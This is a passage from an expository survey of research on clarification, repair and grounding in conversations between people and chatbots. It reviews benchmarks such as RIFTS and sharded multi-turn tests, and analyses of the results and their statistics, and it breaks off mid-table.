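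To judge the fit, the program searches the web for pictures that match the words and compares their shapes with the tangrams. This step is the program's weak part. On recorded human games, its first choice after a single message was right 41.66 percent of the time, and the right figure was among its top five 83.56 percent of the time. People choose correctly about 77 to 80 percent of the time at that stage, and chance is 8.3 percent. In February, Bingham (2026) claimed in *A Multimodal Framework for Aligning Human Linguistic Descriptions with Visual Perceptual Data* that the program beat people, whose accuracy he put at only 20 percent. That figure seems to have been the human error rate, and the August paper gives the correct comparison.

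In September, Bingham (2026) kept the picture search in *TRACE* and left the record of pacts for future work. The paper compares the search with six models trained to match images with text. These models got between 15 and 39 percent of first descriptions right. So no one has yet shown that a written record of pacts improves play, and the program that had one never played in a live game.

The idea is still attractive because a person could read and correct the list, which nobody can do with what a chat model has inferred from its history. But in this version, "settled" means only that the program has one figure left. The director hasn't seen the list or accepted anything on it, so the name is not yet common ground by Clark and Schaefer's standard.

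## Clarification, repair and follow-up in conversation records

Most real conversations with a chatbot, unlike reference games, have no known correct answer. Someone who asks for a cover letter may not know exactly what they want, and nobody else can check whether the chatbot understood the request. Researchers therefore count how often people and models make moves to reach an understanding, such as asking what the other meant or correcting a mistake, and compare the two.

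### Labelling the turns

Researchers choose a short list of grounding acts and independently label a small sample of turns by hand. They then have a language model label the same sample, and if its labels match theirs well enough, they use it to label thousands more. They can then compare, for example, how often assistants and users ask for clarification.

The comparison is only as good as the labels, so researchers report how far the human labellers agree, usually as Cohen's kappa:

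κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two people each mark 10 percent of turns as clarification requests. If they picked those turns at random, they would still agree on 82 percent of all turns, since both would leave most of them unmarked. If they actually agree on 90 percent, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is only moderate. The correction matters because clarification requests are rare in almost every collection of conversations.

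Labellers have most trouble telling clarification requests from follow-up questions. "Do you mean Paris, Texas?" checks what the partner meant, while "How long will you be there?" asks for more information and implies that the asker has understood. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, recommend Luciana Benotti and Patrick Blackburn's test of putting "OK" before the question. If the result sounds awkward, the question is probably a clarification request.

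### Models in place of human experts

Shaikh and colleagues tested whether a model would ground where a person did. They took 100 typed conversations from each of three collections, which covered emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. One person in each conversation acts as the expert. For each expert message, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the original human conversation up to that point, with an instruction such as to play a therapist, and had it write the next message. Each expert message therefore has a machine counterpart written from the same history.

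In one lesson, a student talked about being the leader of the class, and the teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" to check what the student meant. GPT-3.5 instead replied that this was great to hear and that leading a class is a big responsibility, which would have suited the remark almost as well if the model had misunderstood it.

Two of the researchers labelled a sample of messages, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.72. GPT-4 labelled the rest after scoring 0.89 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing an act and marking one that isn't there. The table gives the percentage of the expert's messages that contained each act.

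| Conversations | Follow-ups: people / GPT-3.5 | Acknowledgments: people / GPT-3.5 | Clarification requests: people / GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9 / 10.8 | 12.9 / 1.1 | 3.1 / 0 |
| English lessons | 12.0 / 11.6 | 16.6 / 5.7 | 3.8 / 0.6 |
| Persuasion | 8.2 / 1.7 | 6.1 / 1.8 | 0.3 / 0 |

Shaikh and colleagues put the average shortfall at 77.5 percent, which seems too high for follow-ups. By the rates in the table, GPT-3.5 asked about half as many follow-up questions as people did overall, and nearly as many in the lessons. It hardly ever asked for clarification, but people didn't do that often either.

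A model could also match the human rate but ask at the wrong moments, so the researchers computed kappa between GPT-3.5's acts and the human expert's, turn by turn. It averaged about 0.11 for follow-ups and for acknowledgments, and almost exactly zero for clarification requests. Kappa between people on the emotional support conversations was much higher but still not high, averaging just under 0.4.

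### What training did to the gap

Developers usually train a chat model in two stages after it has learned to predict text. Instruction tuning uses examples of good answers, and preference training uses pairs of answers in which a person or another model preferred one. Shaikh and colleagues put the open model Mistral 7B through both stages, saved ten versions during each, and tested every version on the emotional support conversations.

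Instruction tuning made no consistent difference. During preference training, agreement with the human supporters fell steadily for all three acts, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89. Follow-ups dropped from 20 to 16 percent of messages, but acknowledgments rose from 12 to 19 percent and clarification requests from 0.5 to 0.9 percent, so the model was mostly getting worse at choosing when to use each act. In a separate family of models that other researchers had trained on human preferences, both the rates and the agreement fell.

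The preference data are a likely reason for this. In the set used for Mistral, 18.4 percent of the rejected answers contained a question, compared with 13.8 percent of the preferred ones. People who judge a single reply tend to favour one that attempts the task, and they do not see how a question would have helped later in the conversation.

The researchers also told GPT-3.5 to ask for clarification when necessary, use follow-up questions and acknowledge feelings. Its follow-ups rose from 11 to 42 percent of messages, compared with 28 percent for the human supporters. Its clarification requests rose from none to about 1 percent, but they coincided with the supporters' requests slightly less often than expected by chance. These models date from 2023, and a newer one may time its questions better, but the experiment is a good reason not to use the number of questions as a score.

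### How much people ask when they type

The human rate depends on the task and the medium. Mohapatra and colleagues studied two games, using labels based on Traum's grounding acts. In the typed game, two players move through virtual rooms and try to end up in the same one. In the spoken game, two people on an audio call look for differences between their pictures.

The typists made 42 requests for repair (the category that includes clarification requests) in 5,131 utterances, under 1 percent, while the speakers made 339 in 4,934, about 7 percent. Speakers also made more repairs, 977 against 86, and went back to something they had already grounded 630 times against 27. One spoken pair needed 85 utterances to ground a single piece of information. Typists relied much more on simply moving on. Typed utterances are much shorter than a chatbot's turns, so these rates don't apply directly to chatbots,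 but people who type to each other can get by with few questions.

Mohapatra and colleagues then trained T5, a language model from 2020, to label the acts. In the typed game, it correctly labelled 99 percent of the utterances that opened a new unit but none of the requests for repair. It also missed every request for repair in the spoken game, even after they gave rare acts more weight in training. An automatic labeller can therefore do well on common acts and still miss the rare ones that matter most here.

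In work summarised on their lab's website, Mohapatra and colleagues also tested whether models take account of a speaker's corrections. They paired a reply that reflected a correction with a fluent one that ignored it, and checked which the model treated as more probable. GPT-4 did well. Smaller models tended to be influenced by the original word, such as "chair", even after the speaker had changed it to "table". Training that penalised the wrong reply fixed much of this in models with about seven billion parameters.

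### What users and chatbots do in real logs

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) moved from simulated replies to real ones. Eric Horvitz, who helped design the Quartet receptionist, co-wrote the paper. The team used 55,344 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from people who shared their data in return for free access to OpenAI's models, and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, they used 490 dialogues from MultiWOZ, in which one person makes bookings and enquiries and another plays the assistant.

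Their list of acts covers both sides of the conversation and sorts them by how grounding is going.

| Group | Act | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing | Next turn | The partner takes the expected next step, such as answering |
| Advancing | Acknowledgment | "I see", or a repeat of part of the request |
| Advancing | Follow-up | A request that builds on the last turn: "Can you make it longer?" |
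| Disambiguating | Clarification | A question about what the other meant, or a move to clear it up in advance |
| Disambiguating | Over-response | A reply with more than the other reasonably asked for |
| Addressing | Repair | "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python" |
| Addressing | Reformulation | The user puts the same request in other words |
| Addressing | Restart | The user begins a new session with the same request |

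Three of the researchers labelled 108 messages. They disagreed at first, mainly over clarifications and follow-ups, then discussed the cases and labelled them again, which brought the average kappa to 0.71. GPT-4o-mini, which labelled the rest, had an F1 score of 0.75 overall and 0.67 on clarifications. The clarification score is very uncertain because the sample contained only seven clarifications.

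| Percentage of turns, unless stated | Person with chatbot (WildChat, Bing Chat) | Person with human assistant (MultiWOZ) |
|---|---|---|
| User repairs or reformulates | 23 | 7 |
| User clarifies | 6 | 3 |
| Assistant clarifies | 2 | 2 |
| User's follow-ups compared with assistant's | 15.6 times as many | 1.7 times as many |
| Assistant over-responds | 45 | 5 |

In WildChat, where the researchers could identify returning users, 10.7 percent of those users' sessions were restarts, meaning the session opened with a repair or reformulation of something the user had asked in the previous half hour.

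The abstract reports that models were three times less likely to clarify than humans, but the humans in that comparison are the chatbots' own users. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ clarified in 2 percent of turns, the same as the models, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot asks less than a person would in its place. Users had to correct chatbots far more often than they corrected human assistants, which is better evidence that chatbots asked too little.

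MultiWOZ is a poor match for open chat. An assistant who books trains needs a day, a destination and a time, and can see which of them the caller hasn't given, but there is no such list for a short story or advice about a friend. The gap in follow-ups has a similar problem, because "Can you make it longer?" is what someone in charge of a task says, and the chatbot isn't in charge. The difference in over-responding is harder to attribute to this mismatch because it is so large, at 45 percent against 5. A long answer that covers several readings of a request can make a clarifying question unnecessary, but it gives the user more to read.

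### Does one failure lead to another?

Shaikh and colleagues also found that problems in a conversation are more likely after earlier ones. In WildChat, the first turn had a 0.12 chance of being an addressing act (a repair, a reformulation or a restart). When it was one, the chance that the next turn was too rose to 0.30. In Bing Chat, the chance rose from 0.08 to 0.32. Successful turns followed the same pattern, with the chance of an advancing act rising from 0.32 to 0.47 in WildChat. The researchers call this compounding and conclude that early failures lead to later ones.

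They may be right, since a misunderstanding in the conversation history can mislead a model again. But the same figures could come from some conversations simply being harder than others. Imagine that one conversation in five is hard, and that in those the user has to correct the model 40 percent of the time at every turn, whatever happened before. In the easy ones the figure is 5 percent. The overall rate is then

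0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.12

and the chance of a second correction straight after a first is

(0.2 × 0.40² + 0.8 × 0.05²) ÷ 0.12 ≈ 0.28

That is nearly the observed 0.30, and in this example no failure causes another. An early correction is therefore a useful warning that more will follow, and a system could respond to it by checking its understanding or handing the conversation over to a person. An experiment would be needed to find out whether preventing the first failure would prevent the later ones.

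### The RIFTS benchmark

The researchers next tried to predict trouble before the model had replied. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on WildChat conversations with a marker after each user message to show which group of acts the user's next message fell into. The trained forecaster predicts that marker from a new request alone, but its predictions are weak. Given one request that led to a particular outcome and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 61 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

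They used it to build RIFTS, a set of 1,740 real opening requests. From the requests on which the forecaster had been right, they kept those with its strongest predictions, in four groups:

- Addressing: requests so incomplete that the user will probably have to correct the reply, such as a block of code with no question.
- Disambiguating: requests that need some context, such as "What causes tailbone pain?"
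- Advancing: tasks that call for more rounds, such as naming a blog.
- No grounding: complete requests, such as which of two slogans is better.

A model scores a point if it clarifies in the first two groups, follows up in the third, and does neither in the fourth.

GPT-4o and o3-mini scored 25 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 27 percent, and the average over seven models was 23 percent. Shaikh and colleagues note that this is worse than the 33 percent expected from random choice. A more telling baseline is a model that never asks a question, which would score 24 percent because 139 of the 578 test requests need none. The seven models behaved almost exactly like this baseline, scoring 96 percent on those 139 requests and 2 percent on the rest.

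To improve the score, the researchers used the forecaster to decide when to add an instruction to the prompt. They told the model to ask for clarification when the forecaster predicted trouble, and to answer and then follow up when it predicted further rounds. With this help, Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.5 percent, twice as much as any model without it. The gain looks smaller beside the 50 percent (291 of 578 requests) that a model would score by always asking for clarification, though such a model would be tiresome to use.

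RIFTS also bases its correct answers on what users did next, so no one judged whether a clarifying question would have served them better. Someone who asks what causes tailbone pain may be happy with a list of causes and then want to ask about one of them. The forecaster also learned from problems people had with OpenAI's 2023 and 2024 models. RIFTS is good evidence that models of that period almost never asked a clarifying question before answering, but weaker evidence about how often they should have.

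### Why transcripts don't teach when to ask

Madureira and Schlangen (2024), in *It Couldn't Help But Overhear*, doubt that models can learn when to ask for clarification from transcripts of human conversation. Like Schober and Clark's overhearers, a model trained this way takes no part in the conversation. The transcript also records only one reaction at each point, although another person might have reacted differently. When Alice says that magpies are building a nest outside, Bob might say "Awesome!" or "I saw that", or he might ask "Building what?" If he asks, the transcript records his question but not what he failed to hear.

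Madureira and Schlangen ran a pilot with CoDraw, a game in which one player describes a clip-art scene and the other reconstructs it. At each of 90 points, three people read the game's history, saw the picture so far, and decided whether they would ask for clarification. The original player had asked at half of these points. One of the three asked at 36 percent of them and another at 85 percent. The average kappa among the three was 0.18. It dropped to 0.06, barely better than chance, when the original player was counted as a fourth judge.

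They also report that the three people had an F1 score of 0.51 at predicting the original player's decisions, against 0.41 for the best models, but the two scores aren't comparable. The models were tested on the whole game, where only about 11 percent of the second player's utterances are clarification requests, so a score of 0.41 shows that they had learned something. The people were tested at points where half are requests, and their score was no better than guesswork, since someone who asked every time would score 0.67.

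Madureira and Schlangen acknowledge that their study is small, with three judges and 90 points, but their explanation is still useful. They distinguish an utterance's clarification potential, everything someone could reasonably ask about it, from clarification need, what a particular person has to ask given what they know. Readers of a transcript can judge the potential, but the need depends on what that player knew. This is also a reason to interpret the low agreement between GPT-3.5 and human experts carefully, because a question the expert didn't ask may have been just as good. Madureira and Schlangen suggest training models by letting them take part in conversations, which requires either real users or good simulations of them.

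### Friction in recent conversations

WildChat's data ends in 2024, but *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran the analysis with a tool in which Claude answers the researchers' questions about each conversation. The researchers saw only totals for groups of similar conversations, not the conversations themselves.

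Claude found friction, defined as anything that slows the user's progress towards a goal, in 49.7 percent of conversations. The model alone caused 38.6 percent of these cases, mostly by reaching the limits of what it could do (28.5 percent) or by making things up (8.3 percent). Users alone caused 19.4 percent, nearly always by leaving something out. In the largest group, 42.0 percent, the user left something out and the model then misread the request. Clark and Schaefer would see this as a failure of both partners, since either could have corrected the misunderstanding.

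Shao and colleagues counted friction as productive when it led to clarification, refinement or learning. They give no overall figure for productive friction, but in a third of topics, including debugging and brand design, friction was frequent and a high share of it was productive. Those topics accounted for 41 percent of the consequential and high-stakes tasks.

Users actively tried to recover in 78.7 percent of the conversations with friction. The researchers classified these attempts using the list of acts from *Navigating Rifts*.

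| What the user did | Result |
|---|---|
| Challenged the model's reasoning | Productive in 81.5 percent of cases |
| Asked for a simpler answer | Productive in 80.3 percent |
| Corrected a factual error | Productive in 76.8 percent |
| Disambiguated, for example by asking a question (all cases) | Productive in 67.1 percent |
| Repaired (all cases) | Productive in 61.8 percent |
| Put the same request in other words | Unproductive in 19.8 percent |
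| Reworded the request after removing an image | Unproductive in 40.4 percent |

Telling the model what was wrong seems to work better than asking again. Grounding theory would predict this, since a reworded request doesn't show the partner where the misunderstanding lies. Part of the difference may come from the users, since someone who can challenge the model's reasoning probably knows the subject and might have got a good result anyway.

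The labels deserve some caution because the researchers tested each question on only ten WildChat conversations, comparing Claude's answers with their own. The answers matched 56 percent of the time on the first attempt, and the researchers reworded the questions until the answers matched every time. This agreement doesn't show that the wording works on new conversations. Anthropic (2026) reports that some questions that did well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's own traffic. Restarts came to only 0.8 percent, but the tool couldn't detect users who gave up and opened a new chat, and those are most of what *Navigating Rifts* counted. Friction also includes clarification loops, so a model could raise the friction total by asking questions. Shao and colleagues don't report how often Claude asked, so their data can't show whether the 2 percent has changed.

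### Failures that nobody mentions

Counting repairs misses failures that users don't object to. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, looked for failures to which the user gave no overt reaction. A Claude model read 168,563 WildChat conversations and judged that the user's goal had gone unmet in 29,640 of them, or 18 percent. The user corrected the model, complained or showed some other clear sign of trouble in only 6,582 of those, so 78 percent of the failures were invisible.

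The most common kind was drift, in which the model works towards a goal close to the user's but different from it. Another frequent kind was the confidence trap, which *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) defines as a wrong answer that the model gives with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts without challenge. That paper applies the same categories to a newer and larger version of WildChat. Visible failures were unusually common in software development, where users can run the code and see that it doesn't work.

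The 78 percent figure depends partly on how short the conversations are. Nearly two-thirds consist of a single request and a reply, and a user who leaves at that point has no turn in which to object. Among longer conversations, 54.7 percent of failures were still invisible. Potts and Sudhof also had two other models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, label 2,000 of the conversations, and the kinds of failure appeared in similar proportions.

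Claude Opus 4.6 also reviewed about 1,000 of the failures to find out why they had happened. In 79 percent, the original model had answered when it could have pointed out an ambiguity or asked for specifics. This is the most direct evidence in these records that not asking does harm, although it too is one model's opinion of another. The request was truly ambiguous or incomplete in only 45 percent of the failures, so a question would probably have prevented fewer than 79 percent of them.

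These results undermine the assumption that a conversation is well grounded if it keeps moving forward. In Clark and Schaefer's theory, the next relevant turn is evidence of understanding, and a labeller will mark a user's new request as an advancing act. If the user hasn't noticed that the last answer was wrong, the conversation will still look well grounded to both participants and to anyone counting the acts in the log.

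### When a question is worth asking

A low rate of clarifying questions is a fault only when the model lacked information it needed. Of 100 requests to convert a file or translate a sentence, perhaps two leave out anything important, so a model that asks twice is doing well. The same rate would be far too low for 100 people who write only "help me with my contract". Conversation logs mix both kinds of request and seldom record what the user wanted, so they don't show how often the model needed to ask, which is the figure needed to judge its rate.

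Clarifying questions can also be excessive or unhelpful. Mohapatra and colleagues contrast an assistant that orders pizza from a place the user never mentioned with one that asks twenty questions before a simple task. Some users also can't answer the questions. In *Alignment Has a Fantasia Problem*, Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue that people often write to a chatbot before they have worked out what they want. Someone who asks for productivity tips may be burnt out, and asking which tips they prefer won't reveal that. The user may need to see a rough draft or a few alternatives to work out what they want.

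Clarifying questions can also mislead people. *Is That Clear?* (2026) raises the possibility that people who have answered a model's clarifying questions feel better understood, and so check its answer less carefully even when it contains errors. For example, someone who has spent five minutes answering a chatbot's questions about a tenancy dispute may send the letter it writes without noticing that it cites the wrong clause.

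## Tests that spread a task's information over several turns

Logs seldom record what the user wanted, so some researchers start from a task with a known answer. They split the request into pieces, give a model one piece per message, and compare the result with the same model's result when it gets the whole request at once.

### Cutting up an instruction

The best-known test of this kind comes from Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They call the pieces shards. One of their tasks is a school arithmetic problem about a boy called Jay, who is making snowballs. The problem asks how long he will take to have 60, and it becomes five shards:

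1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 in total.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

Eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. A model that has seen only the first four shards seems to have everything it needs, and 60 ÷ 20 gives 3 hours. When the fifth shard arrives, the model has to drop that answer and start again. Suppose it patches the answer instead. In 3 hours 24 snowballs melt, and Jay needs another 1.2 hours to replace them, which makes 4.2 hours. That is wrong, because the snowballs go on melting while he makes the replacements. (The patched answer is invented, but it shows the kind of mistake the test can bring out.)

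The first shard always gives the overall aim. Each of the others gives one piece of information and has to make sense in any order. A language model proposed the splits, and two of the researchers reviewed every instruction. They also threw out any instruction on which a model scored more than a fifth lower when it got the shards as a single list.

GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It opens with the first shard, reads the reply, then picks whichever remaining shard fits best and words it to suit the conversation. If the model being tested asks how fast Jay works, the user should tell it. Other software checks each reply for a complete answer and grades any it finds. The conversation ends when the model gets the answer right or the user runs out of shards, so a model can have several tries. Nobody tells the model that more information is coming.

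For comparison, the same model gets the original instruction in one message. In a further control, it gets all the shards in one message as a bulleted list. If a model does well with the list but fails in conversation, the rewording isn't the cause.

### What the models lost

Laban and colleagues ran 600 instructions on 15 models, ten times in each setting, which came to more than 200,000 conversations. The table gives GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100.

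| Task | Original instruction | Shards in one list | One shard per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Arithmetic | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

GPT-4.1 kept an average of 62 percent of its performance across the tasks (the last column divided by the first), a loss of 38 percent. The average loss over all 15 models was 39 percent, with each model's average loss falling between 34 and 50 percent. With the list, models kept 95 percent of their original score.

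Two smaller experiments suggest that the models struggle with revising their answers, rather than with long conversations as such. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did worse even when the instruction came in just two shards. But they did no worse when a translation task was spread over several turns, with two more sentences to translate in each. This may be because new sentences leave the earlier translations as they were, while a melting rate changes the whole answer to Jay's problem.

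Laban and colleagues also ask whether models become less able or less consistent. For each instruction they take the ten scores and compute two figures:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

In the paper's example, a model's average score falls from 90 to 60 on ten instructions. The model might solve six of them every time and never solve the other four, for an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. Or it might solve each of nine instructions in six or seven runs out of ten, for an aptitude of 90 and an unreliability of 90.

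The real models were closer to the inconsistent one. Aptitude fell by 16 percent on average, while unreliability rose by 112 percent, and the best and worst runs of the same instruction were typically 50 points apart. The measures exaggerate this contrast a little. On a pass-or-fail task, a model that succeeds in three runs out of ten still has an aptitude of 100, so a large fall in the pass rate shows up almost entirely as unreliability. Even so, the same request to the same model may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, didn't solve this. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's unreliability on complete instructions fell from 17.8 to 2.8, but in the conversations it was still about 30.

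All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the loss shrank from 39 to 33 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The headline's "up to" is misleading, because the 33 percent figure updates the earlier average of 39 percent. On Python, some of the newer models lost only 10 to 20 percent.

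*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (September 2026) tested question answering with and without software that looks up documents for the model. Accuracy fell in both cases when the question came in pieces. The highest-scoring model, 5.6 Luna, lost an average of 5.4 points on a 100-point scale, with significant losses in 28 of 35 combinations of search method and question set. The average loss is far less than a third, but the tasks differ, so the two figures don't show a trend.

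### Answering too soon, and three other habits

Laban and colleagues looked through their conversations for causes and blame four habits.

Models answer before they have enough information. On the code and arithmetic tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model gave its first full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth. This is a correlation, and a model may answer later for reasons that also make it more likely to succeed.

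The models also build on their earlier answers instead of replacing them. Final answers were 20 to 300 percent longer in conversation than in a single turn, and even the correct programs were 27 percent longer. This fits the snowball answer, in which the model keeps an old assumption and adds corrections around it.

In the summary task, each turn added new documents and the summaries had to cite their sources, so the citations show which turns the models drew on. By the eighth turn, 20 percent of citations went to documents from that turn, and 8 percent each to documents from the second and third turns. So the models made less use of information from the middle of a conversation, although the difference was smaller in the stronger models.

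Finally, the models write too much. When Laban and colleagues sorted each instruction's ten runs by reply length, the shortest scored 10 to 50 percent higher than the longest on five of the six tasks. Longer replies contain more guesses, which the model can later mistake for something the user said. The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote replies a third longer than the others and got lost just as badly.

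### Is the simulated user to blame?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, think these habits are mostly reasonable. Training rewards a model for being helpful, and users get impatient with endless questions, so a provisional answer is a sensible reply to an incomplete request. The trouble starts because the simulated user never says that the answer is wrong. After the model answers "3 hours", the simulated user says only that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes.

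Clark and Schaefer's theory partly supports this objection, because a relevant next turn counts as acceptance. A person who heard the remark about melting might well take it as a small addition to an answer that still stood. Liu and colleagues say that models make the same inference, treating a fragment that continues the conversation as confirmation of their earlier assumptions.

They split the model's task in two:

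P(response | conversation) = Σ P(response | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The sum covers every request the user might be making. The first factor is how well the model carries out a given request, and the second is how well it identifies the user's request. In their tests, GPT-5.2 scored 92.7 on complete instructions and 48.5 on sharded ones. If a misread request never leads to a right answer, GPT-5.2 read the sharded requests correctly about 52 percent of the time (48.5 ÷ 92.7).

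To improve the second factor, they put another language model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. It reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. A separate model writes the mediator's rules by comparing failed conversations with the full instructions they were based on, using five examples per task. They tested this on four of Laban's tasks, with the shards in a logical order.

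| Model | Complete instruction | One shard per turn | With the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator recovers 20 to 24 points, or 55 to 62 percent of the loss. Two methods of keeping facts available to the model helped GPT-4o-mini much less. A summary of the conversation brought its score to 54.7, and a memory system that stores facts about the user brought it to 56.5. So forgetting what the user said does not fully explain the loss.

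The mediator's success doesn't show that the user was the problem, though. It passes only the rewritten request to the assistant, so the assistant never sees its own earlier answers. One of the rules the mediator learned was to take figures only from the user and ignore the AI's replies. The mediator would therefore also help if a model's main difficulty is that it relies too heavily on its earlier answers.

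Liu and colleagues also argue that no larger model could close the gap, because the information a user leaves out is absent from the conversation. That is true after the second shard, but by the last one the user has supplied all the information, and the list control shows that models can use it. To support their claim that the loss is the same for all models, they put it at about 60 percent, but that is roughly what the models kept in Laban's results.

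An experiment by Laban and colleagues separates the two explanations better than anything in the later paper. They added a final message in which the user repeats every shard. If the problem came only from the user giving information in shards, this message should have fixed it.

| Model | One shard per turn | Same, then everything repeated | Shards in one list, no earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
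| GPT-4o-mini | 50.4 | 66.5 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 76.6 | 90.9 |

Repeating everything recovers about half of the loss. The user's last message then contains all the information, so the other half of the loss must come from the conversation before it. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, at least for these two models. A decisive test would use the same shards and a user who says "No, that's wrong" after a wrong answer, but neither team ran one.

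Liu and colleagues also present the mediator as a way to learn an individual's habits of expression. Their benchmark can't test that, because all its simulated users behave in much the same way.

### Whether a model's own replies help it

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) poses the remaining question of how much of a model's later behavior comes from its own earlier replies when the user's messages stay the same.

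Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using real chats from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM. Three open models and GPT-5.2 answered users' messages from the second turn onward, given different amounts of the conversation history. GPT-5 compared each answer with the one the same model gave when it had the full history.

| What the model saw | Compared with the full history |
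|---|---|
| Every user message, with each earlier reply cut to one sentence | Often better |
| Only the last message and reply | Often about as good |
| Every user message, with the replies blanked out | Quality slightly lower, relevance about the same |
| Only the current message | Much worse |

One reason is that 36.4 percent of the users' later messages needed no history. That also limits what sharded tests can show about everyday chat, because the messages in those tests all depend on one another. When Huang and colleagues blanked out the model's replies in Laban's sharded arithmetic problems, accuracy only partly recovered.

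Context pollution is the harm that a model's earlier replies do to its later ones. In one chat, a user asked for code that groups data with a method called UMAP, and later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. The model kept a setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled GPT-5.2's answers in 150 chats and found pollution in 14.3 percent of turns and 39.3 percent of chats. In the most common kind, the model followed an assumption or storyline from an earlier reply over the user's latest instruction.

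To find out whether length alone was the cause, Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, such as Wikipedia passages. All 96 cases in the three most common categories disappeared. This evidence is limited, because a model can't carry over a false fact that is no longer there, and some cases would probably have disappeared on a second attempt anyway. In one answer, GPT-5.2 apologised that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies", as though it had written the filler.

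Deleting a model's replies can't be the general remedy, because they are part of what the partners have agreed. In another of the chats, the user responded to the assistant's list of references with "The second one is not working." That message can't be understood without the list, just as "yes, do that" can't be understood without the proposal before it. Summaries keep this context, which may be why they did best. Huang and colleagues also trained a small classifier to decide at each turn whether GPT-5.2 needed its earlier replies, and it kept over 99 percent of the performance with 87 percent of the text.

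### Finding the turn that went wrong

Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, present Loci, a system meant to let an assistant respond to a rejected answer without either keeping everything it has understood so far or starting again. Loci keeps a list of what the assistant took each exchange to mean and works out which entry is most likely to be wrong.

Suppose a traveller asks for a direct flight under £200, "not before 6 p.m.", and the assistant records the first two conditions correctly but notes the time as "before 6 p.m.". Only one flight fits all three notes, and the traveller rejects it. Four other flights fail only the time condition, one fails only because it isn't direct, and none fails only on price. If exactly one note is wrong and the assistant has no other evidence, there is a four in five chance that the mistake is the time.

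Loci generalises this to several mistakes. It gives every possible target x a probability b(x) in the light of the rejection, and scores each note i by the total probability of the targets that the note rules out:

score of note i = Σ b(x), over every x that note i excludes

The assistant carries on if the highest score is low, asks the user to confirm that point if it is moderate, and drops the note without asking if it is high.

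Morosini and colleagues first tried Loci on a version of Twenty Questions in which they planted the misreadings. When the assistant misread half of the exchanges, the exchange Loci ranked as the most likely mistake was a real one in 74.4 percent of failed games, against 62.8 percent for the best alternative. The researchers then let Llama 3.1 8B ask its own questions and make its own mistakes. In each of four domains, the model needed 46 to 79 percent fewer extra exchanges to reach the right answer with Loci than with the best alternative. Loci also did better than asking the same model to find its own errors, though Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024.

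The gain was much smaller with booking requests from MultiWOZ, where Loci took 2.63 extra exchanges and starting again took 3.17. Asking for four or five details a second time doesn't take long. The method also needs a user who doesn't change their mind and a complete list of the things the user might want, which is possible for flights but not for a cover letter.

Loci in effect makes up for a user saying "no" without identifying which detail is wrong. If the user does identify it, the assistant doesn't need to do the calculation.

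### Noticing that something is missing

It would be better still for a system to notice that information is missing before it answers. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built 423 sharded conversations and marked, at each of 1,661 points, whether the user had given enough information to answer. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell the two cases apart.

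In 74 to 98 percent of conversations, probes trained on single unanswerable questions classified the user's information as complete one or two turns too early. Probes trained on the conversations themselves ranked an incomplete point above a complete one about 93 percent of the time. But a classifier that used only the user's words did so 91 percent of the time, and position in the conversation alone did as well as the probe. So there is no good evidence that the probes detected anything about missing information that wasn't already apparent from the text.

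The researchers then used the probe to decide when a model should ask a question. The simulated user could answer only with a shard it hadn't yet given. The table shows the percentage of conversations that succeeded.

| What the model does | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies as usual | 76 | 60 | 51 | 81 |
| Has an instruction to ask when unsure | 76 | 81 | 46 | 77 |
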